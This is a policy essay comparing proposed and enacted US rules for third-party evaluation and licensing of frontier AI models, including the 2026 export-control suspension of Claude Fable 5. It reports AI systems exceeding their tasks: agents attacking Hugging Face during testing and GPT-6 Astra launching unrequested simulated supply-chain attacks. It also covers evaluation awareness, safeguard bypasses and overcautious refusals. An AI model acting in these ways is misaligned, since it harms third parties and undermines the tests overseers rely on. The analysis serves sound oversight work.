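Developers still mostly judge their own models, as OpenAI did in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone and asks for evidence that others can verify. But no American law yet requires frontier developers to let outsiders test their models. Illinois will require audits from 2028, several bills in Congress go further, and Anthropic has drafted its own bill. These measures use similar language about independence and assessment, but they differ a good deal in what would happen to a dangerous model.

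### Six choices in an evaluation rule

A law that makes evaluation compulsory has to specify which models it covers. If it uses a capability threshold instead of a compute or revenue threshold, somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law covers it, so the law needs a cheap screening test. Thresholds also become outdated. Better training methods may produce the same abilities with less compute, but the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Department only raise its compute threshold of 10^26 operations, not lower it.

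The timing of tests also matters. A test just before release examines nearly the same model that customers will get, but it comes too late to prevent anything that goes wrong inside the company before then. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts. Representative Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, but the bill would probably not have covered the attack, because it applies only to systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. Testing before internal use closes this gap. Testing during training gives the earliest warning, though later training can add abilities that the early version lacked.

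How often models are tested also matters. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that the length of cyber tasks models can complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every four months. At that pace, models would be able to handle tasks roughly eight times as long between yearly tests.

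The tester could be a government agency, a private body that the government approves, or a firm that the developer picks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would accept either of the first two, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. He wants the tester to check whether a model can help with biological weapons, whether it can hack, whether people can keep control of it, and how far it can automate AI research.

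What testers can learn depends on their access. Using only the public product, they can check whether its filters work. Testing the model without filters shows them what a thief could do with stolen weights. Training records and the model's written reasoning help explain why it behaved as it did.

The law also needs a standard for judging the result. This could be the developer's own safety framework, a fixed threshold that applies to everyone, or a general judgement that the risk is acceptable. Using the developer's own framework is simplest, but it favours companies that promised little.

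The last choice is what the law should require after a bad result. Suppose a tester finds that a new model can attack a power company's network without human help. If the law requires only that the tester report this to an official, the government gets fuller information from a more credible source, but the developer can still start selling the model the next morning.

To change that, the law has to require a repair, delay the release or give somebody the power to stop the model. It also has to specify what happens while the developer disputes the finding. The developer benefits from a long dispute if the model stays in use, but withdrawing the model hurts the company and its customers if the test was wrong.

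### Illinois audits the framework

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 on 29 May 2026 (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, 2026), and it was law by July. It requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party to audit it each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

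According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must assess the developer's internal controls. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of what it publishes.

Latham & Watkins say the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements in general, while DLA Piper (2026), who quote the clause, tie the audit to the section on safety frameworks. On either reading, the auditor compares a company's conduct with its documents and the statute, and the audit does not require anyone to test a model. An unfavourable audit would help the state prove a violation, but developers do not have to wait for an audit before releasing a model.

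Two California bills from 2025 addressed independent evaluation without making it compulsory. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

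### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are two stages of one project. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and set penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also provided for independent verification organisations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

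After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors reworked the parts that concern the Commerce Department into the FRONTIER Act, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. The House sent the bill, H.R. 9925, to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two layers of outside checking. The lower layer applies to developers that, over three years, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, which includes laboratories that spend heavily before they sell much. These developers must hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, but the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks.

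The upper layer applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They must retain an independent verification organisation licensed by Commerce. The verifier judges whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate for both internal use and released models. The bill's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

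This layer comes close to compulsory evaluation, but the bill does not explicitly require the verifier to test the model. A would-be verifier submits a plan with its benchmarks and methods, and Commerce decides whether the plan is good enough. How close the layer comes in practice therefore depends largely on which plans Commerce accepts.

The procedure runs as follows.

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. The report lists weaknesses and recommends corrections.
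2. Within 14 days the developer tells the verifier what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within another seven days the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer passes the opinion to Commerce with a summary of the findings.
5. If the verifier determines at any time that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

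The first four steps produce information. A developer that refuses access or fails to answer faces fines of up to $1 million a day, but the section on verification does not itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Commerce is supposed to write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules could create that obligation. Without them, a developer could receive an adverse opinion twice a year and publish a redacted version each time without acting on the recommendations.

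If the Secretary found an imminent risk, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

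The bill's definition of "imminent" is ambiguous. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable chance of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Read literally, the *risk* must be present but the disaster may be years away, so the Secretary could act on a dangerous ability as soon as a tester found it. On a narrower reading, the disaster itself must be close, so most bad results would be left to the reporting cycle. If Congress kept the wording, a court would probably have to decide which reading applies.

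### Anthropic's draft and the November plans

Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's account of 16 October, says developers would have to test their models, publish the results and submit to periodic review by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

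Under the FRONTIER Act, an order takes effect when the developer receives it, and the developer can contest it afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must persuade a judge first, which protects better against a mistaken or political order but less well against a fast-moving danger. Anthropic's draft also covers fewer dangers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and certain crimes that a model might commit without meaningful human oversight.

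Anthropic would be subject to the law it proposes, and it has a recent reason to want a judge involved. CNA reports that in June the US government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

In the House, Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She published a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast. The original bill would override Illinois's audit rule before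 the first audit took place, but the revision would keep state laws that protect people better. Lieu is drafting a separate House bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would put the government in charge of testing. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) each covered model before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The NSA would test whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, which brings the bill close to licensing.

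Senator Maria Cantwell has published principles but no bill. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), her framework would require developers to promptly report dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over agents. As with Biden's reporting requirement, developers could meet this duty without reporting much if they did little testing.

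| Design | Who checks | What they judge | After a bad result | Status, late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditor the developer hires, yearly | Compliance with the law's framework rules; internal controls | Published findings and recommendations | Law; audits from January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, lower layer | Auditor the developer hires, yearly | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Published summary and redacted report; fines for violations | In House committee; revision announced |
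| FRONTIER Act, upper layer | Verifier licensed by Commerce, at least every six months | Whether safeguards keep risk acceptable | Written response; suspension by the Secretary if the risk is imminent | Same bill |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, before release | Cyber abilities and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release generally waits for the NSA's recommendations | In House committees |
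| Anthropic's draft | Evaluator registered with Commerce, periodically | The developer and its models | A judge may halt the model at Commerce's request | Private draft |

### What outside testers have found

Outside testers have already found model behaviour that a regulator would want to know about. In September 2026, AISI published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off. In a fully simulated environment, the model, without being asked, carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on, against targets outside its assignment. It did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

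Those figures show that Astra could carry out such an attack and sometimes would, but they don't measure how often customers would see one, because the public version has filters and real networks differ from simulated ones. The increase from one model to the next is more informative than either figure alone.

Tests become unreliable when a model is too capable for them. METR expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A law could use this result with some confidence if it imposed extra duties at eight hours, but not if it imposed them at 40, because METR cannot use its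 current tasks to tell a 20-hour model from a 60-hour one.

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, the highest failure rate still plausible after *n* clean runs. After 1,000 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

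An evaluation may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use if the model can tell it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human baseline was 0.92. Those models are now well over a year old, and newer ones may do better.

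A model that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being tested, which would make a good result weaker evidence of safety. It might also behave worse than it would in real use, for example by attacking a network more freely because it takes the network for a simulation. Testers can partly check for both problems by making tests more realistic and reading the model's reasoning, which is one reason a law should give them more than ordinary user access.

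### Objections and replies

Anthropic acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that "the discipline of evaluating and governing" frontier AI is young and that the company is more confident about some of its proposals than others. A statute that listed today's tests would soon be out of date. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this by requiring verifiers to explain how they will keep their methods current, and by requiring Commerce to revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods become obsolete.

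That works better for the tests than for the standard. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of mass death, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite opinions about the same company. Commerce could license a verifier only after finding its plan "adequate to ensure" that the models it assesses meet the standard. If officials took those words literally, no verifier might qualify. The duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the first licence is issued, so without a licence the upper layer would never take effect.

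Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review. A narrow law needs fewer such organisations, and the spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would leave only a handful of companies in the upper layer. Verifiers could also subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for it, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the supply of verifiers was meeting demand. The lack of clearances is harder to solve, so a government laboratory probably has to run any test that depends on classified knowledge of weapons or of the country's own weaknesses.

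Conflicts of interest are the most serious practical objection, because in most of these designs the developer chooses and pays its examiner. The FRONTIER Act forbids the auditor and the developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. Anthropic's draft has a similar rule on payment. Neither rule removes the auditor's wish to be hired again. To offset this, the bill provides that a verifier can lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

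The same bill weakens another check on verifiers by shielding them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may persuade more firms to enter the business, but it removes much of the fear of liability that helps keep auditors careful. Having Commerce assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers would address the problem more directly. The government would then have to choose well and would need safeguards against political favouritism.

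Developers also reasonably worry about leaks, since a tester may see trade secrets, model weights or working instructions for an attack. The FRONTIER Act would let developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. Restrictions on verifiers would have to be reasonable and narrow, and the verifier's report would have to describe any that materially limited its work. Readers could then judge whether the restrictions had undermined the assessment.

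Compulsory evaluation delays a release if the release has to wait for the test. Under Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act it does not, because the checks run on their own schedule. Gottheimer's bill would hold a model for 30 days and possibly 30 more, a long time in a market where rivals release new models every few weeks. The bill would allow release if the government missed its deadline, which protects developers from a slow agency, but an understaffed agency might let dangerous models through by default.

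Finally, the tests themselves can do harm. The intrusions of 2026 began in developers' own tests, and a law that required more of them could lead to more accidents. Dropping the tests would leave everyone ignorant of the abilities that made the intrusions possible, so it would be better to regulate how testers contain a model. The FRONTIER Act requires a would-be verifier's plan to cover its methods, subcontractors and staff, among other things, but not containment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models. Containment rules should bind outside testers as tightly as developers and take effect before the tests become compulsory.

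### What a test result can justify

These methods are good enough for a law triggered by evidence of danger. If a competent tester shows that a model can do something dangerous, the developer should have to add safeguards and let the tester check them, and an official should be able to stop the model if the danger is grave. Neither step requires the tester to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

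Evaluations will often be inconclusive, because the most capable models are the most likely to exceed what a test can measure. In those cases, a law could require the developer to act as if the model had the ability being tested, much as OpenAI chose to do with Astra in August 2026.

An evaluation that finds no problems supports much weaker conclusions than one that does. The tester can report which dangers it looked for, what access it had, and how large a failure its tests would probably have caught, but it cannot certify that the model is safe. The original SB 813 offered developers protection in court in return for a certificate, so a rule like it would depend on the kind of finding that evaluators are least able to make.

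## Should governments license frontier AI?

Under most of the laws and bills described so far, a developer may proceed while the evidence about a model's dangers is unclear, because officials must find a danger before they can stop the developer. Licensing reverses that default by making it illegal to train or release a model until the developer persuades an authority to permit it, so the developer must wait if the tests are inconclusive.

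Open release by default lets some dangerous models through, while licensing holds back some harmless ones. Licensing makes more sense when the harm is hard to undo. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot from its own servers, but nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Even then, no developer could honestly claim to have proven its model safe. A workable licence has to require things a developer can demonstrate, such as protection of its weights against theft or safeguards that have withstood a stated amount of expert attack.

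### Company, training run, data centre or release

| Licence for | What the authority can judge | Risks it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, monitoring, staff, past conduct | Theft of weights, careless testing, unsafe internal use | Dangers peculiar to one model |
| A training run | The plan, and the precautions around it | Escape or theft during training | Abilities that nobody predicted, or that later training adds |
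| A data centre | Who owns and rents the chips, physical and network security | Secret large-scale training, theft from the site | What tenants compute, and work spread over many small sites |
| A release | The finished model and its safeguards | Misuse by customers, irreversible publication of weights | Everything that happens before the developer applies |

Most people who compare AI to medicines have in mind a release licence, which would not cover what happens before a model is released. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was still testing an unreleased model and would have had no reason to apply for a release licence, so the regulator might never have heard of the model. A release licence would also not cover a thief copying the weights from the developer's servers, or a company privately using a new model to help build the next one. A slow licensing process could even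 increase these risks, because the company would hold a finished, fully capable model while officials read the application.

A licence for the training run could close the gap if its conditions lasted as long as the developer held the model. But officials would have to decide before anyone knew what the model could do, so they could judge only the developer's precautions. A licence for the company would do much the same without requiring a new application for each run.

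### What the proposals would have required

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he would create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He wanted the agency to test for specific dangers, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape, and he also wanted independent audits. He did not say where the licensing threshold should be. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

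Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, developed the idea more carefully in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper recommended that governments begin with safety standards, registration and reporting, and treated licensing as one way to enforce the standards. It warned that requiring a licence only to deploy a model, and not to develop one, might be inadequate because models could be stolen or used internally before release. It also said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and supported licensing only if models became dangerous enough.

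Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework in September 2023 that went further. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, which would apply mostly to the company, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern its data and report incidents. The framework's scope is far wider than the frontier, since many firms can now train a model as good as GPT-4.

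The same senators' Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make evaluation compulsory without creating a full licence. No one could deploy a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a developer that cooperated fully could still deploy a model with terrible test results. The department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which might include a full licence.

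Of the 2026 bills described above, Representative Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest to requiring permission before release, though it lets developers go ahead if the government misses its deadline.

### Medicines

American drug law once had a default like Gottheimer's. Under the 1938 statute, a manufacturer could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubts about thalidomide and kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked and to get the FDA's approval before selling it.

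The modern process has several permissions in it.

1. After laboratory and animal studies, the company files a plan for human trials. It may begin after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold.
2. A first trial gives the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. A second, in up to several hundred patients, looks for early signs that it works.
3. Larger trials, typically of 300 to 3,000 patients, compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment.
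4. The company applies to sell the drug. The FDA aims to decide on a wholly new drug about a year after the application arrives, or eight months for priority cases.
5. After approval, doctors and companies report side effects, and the FDA can change the label or withdraw the drug.

The comparison with FDA approval holds for the burden of proof and for the early stages, when more people are exposed only as evidence accumulates. AI developers could do the same by first giving a model to a few vetted users. But a release licence for AI would lack one advantage of the FDA's system, which controls trials as well as sales.

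The comparison between licensing drugs and licensing AI fails on the evidence available to regulators. Doctors broadly agree on how to run a trial and what counts as a heart attack, and the pill tested is chemically the same as the pill sold. An AI model, however, changes when its developer retrains it, gives it new tools or adjusts a filter. Its users also look for ways around its safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make their pills poisonous.

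Trials miss rare harms too. By the 3/*n* rule used above for clean test runs, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a side effect is compatible with a true rate of one in 1,000. Medicine can tolerate this because most side effects injure people one at a time, and doctors' reports later reveal harms that the trials missed. With the worst AI risks, the first case of harm may already be a catastrophe.

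### Aircraft

Aircraft makers need separate approval for the design, the factory and each finished plane. The manufacturer first agrees with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on which safety rules apply to the design and how it will show compliance. It then carries out engineering analyses, ground tests and flight tests. If the FAA is satisfied, it certifies the design. Airlines need their own certificate to operate, and the FAA can later order repairs or ground a whole fleet.

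This layered system is the better model for AI because it licenses organisations as well as products and continues after the first sale. The FAA also enforces a numerical limit for large passenger aircraft, under which a catastrophic failure must be expected no more than about once per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this through flight alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single plane in continuous flight. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how failures could combine. A neural network has no equivalent parts with known failure rates, so engineers cannot do the same calculation for it.

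Aviation also shows that even a mature licensing system can fail. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees, and did not fully understand a flight-control system that could push the nose down. That system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. At least at first, an AI regulator would know even less about the products it licensed than the FAA knew about the 737 MAX.

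### How the government stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two frontier models without any AI licensing law. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work.

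Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government's letters and press reports establish the following sequence.

1. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. Officials telephoned Anthropic on 12 June.
2. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before the company gave either model to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.
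3. On 26 June a second letter lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes.
4. On 30 June a third letter withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July.

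The controls therefore lasted 18 days. S&P Global (2026) later described them as partially reversed, which fits the second letter but not the third. Reuters saw the third letter and reported that it withdrew the controls on both models (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export licence, effective immediately. Mayer Brown identify two grounds in the letter. One is a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

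Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners. The more fundamental problem is that people who use Fable receive its answers, not the model itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

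The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though an expert might, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) is more sympathetic, arguing that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, could themselves count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

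The Next Web (2026) reported that a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The order's withdrawal a week later may have left the court with nothing to decide.

#### The disputed facts

In his letter, Lutnick named the legal risk of foreign military use but gave no facts to show that these two models posed it. Bloomberg and Reuters had both seen the letter, and their accounts differ but are compatible. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says he gave no basis for the restrictions, while Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, from Reuters, says he cited the danger of foreign military use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also complained that the letter contained no specifics.

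Many accounts also mention a 90-minute deadline, which probably belongs to a request officials made before the order. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials asked during the first call for Fable to come down within 90 minutes (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic wrote that the order itself took effect immediately. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) instead treats the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order.

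Anthropic's response is harder to establish. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. The source close to Anthropic said that the company had received no details and never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be true, since a company can decline to withdraw a product while offering to repair it, but no public record of the calls shows whether they are.

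The most important dispute is over how dangerous the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable. On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, all of them produced the same demonstration, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

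The company ran these tests on its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. But they are specific enough for others to repeat, and the government has published nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office that does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, researchers at that centre tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The emergency looks overstated unless the government has better evidence that it hasn't published.

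#### The terms of release

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick gave broader grounds for lifting the controls, citing Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. In effect, Anthropic now operates under conditions much as a licensed company would, though no statute sets them.

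Foreign governments had no part in any of this. Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen* (2026) that her government had no advance notice. She said Europe had no model of comparable quality, but expected little damage to Dutch business because the ban was short and good alternatives existed. Foreign security teams waited longer than American ones because the approvals of 26 June went to US organisations first. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, notes that both the US and the UK had reviewed Fable before its launch, but it goes too far in calling the model "cleared", since neither review was a legal approval. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the idea that Washington was deliberately using a kill switch against Europe. The evidence supports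 him on motive, though Europeans still lost access.

#### A stopping power without criteria

The episode shows that the US government can already stop some frontier models and has published no criteria for doing so. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced officials had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June order. That order disclaims any authority to require licences, but export-control law is a separate source of power. OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request, and said such a process should not become the long-term default.

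The power depends on foreigners having access, so a company that could verify its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans. It does not stop American staff from training or testing a dangerous model. It is also hard to apply to weights that are already public, because export rules exempt widely published software.

In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked what evidence the department had, whether it had tested rival models against the same standard, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would end the ban. A licensing statute would normally address these questions in advance.

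### Objections to a licence

The Fable episode has become the best example for people who fear political misuse. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether Washington now has a kill switch to use whenever somebody finds a flaw, which will happen often because all software has flaws.

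That is a strong argument against discretionary power, but rejecting licensing would leave existing discretion in place. A statute could require written reasons, one standard for all developers and a quick hearing before a judge. Export-control law is weak on all of these, and it exempts most of the department's decisions from the general statute people use to challenge federal agencies in court. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security, so a judge would correct flagrant abuse more reliably than subtle favouritism.

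Licensing may also entrench the leading companies. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they help write the standards that newcomers must meet. Many people were suspicious for this reason when Altman called for licences in 2023, while OpenAI was ahead. A high threshold protects most small firms today, because few of them can pay for a frontier training run. If the threshold is a fixed amount of computation, it will protect them less as chips get cheaper. An agency would have to keep raising the threshold to exempt them, even though better training methods are a reason to lower it.

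Open-weight models are the hardest to license. Licensing is most valuable for them because publication is irreversible, but an American licence cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing. If Kimi K2.7 can do what Fable did in the Amazon report, then keeping Fable offline did little to hinder attackers and deprived defenders of a tool. Under a sensible licensing regime, regulators would therefore assess how much a model adds to what people can already download. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for the severity of safeguard failures that begins with this assessment, and regulators could use that scale.

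Governments usually set deadlines for slow agencies, but it is hard to decide what should happen when an agency misses one. Automatic approval nearly let thalidomide onto the American market, while officials have no reason to hurry if the product stays blocked until they decide. A possible compromise, based on the staged return of Mythos, is to give vetted users access to the model while the review continues. This would need published rules for choosing those users, because critics called the selection in June unfair and opaque.

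Whether licensing delays let foreign rivals get ahead depends on what the licence covers. A 30-day review before release makes customers wait 30 days for each model, but the delays need not add up if the developer can work on the next model in the meantime. Reviews before every training run do add up, because each generation starts later. A review before release causes less delay, but it misses dangers that arise inside the company before then. Licensing the company avoids most of this trade-off, because officials inspect its security and containment while its work continues.

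### Liability and insurance instead

Opponents of licensing often prefer to let developers release what they like and pay for any harm they cause. This leaves decisions with the people who know the model best, and no official can use it to block a competitor. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth. If a release carries a one-in-1,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that, so its expected loss is $1 billion, and it has a financial reason to spend only a tenth of what the risk would justify on prevention.

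Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk they took and not just for the harm that occurred. The Hugging Face attack is the sort of case he means. But juries would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen, which is close to the problem that evaluators cannot solve.

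Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial stake in preventing harm. An insurer can demand better security, inspect the developer and charge more for reckless work. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has few. With so little data, an insurer may refuse cover, which would turn compulsory insurance into a licence that private companies grant or withhold.

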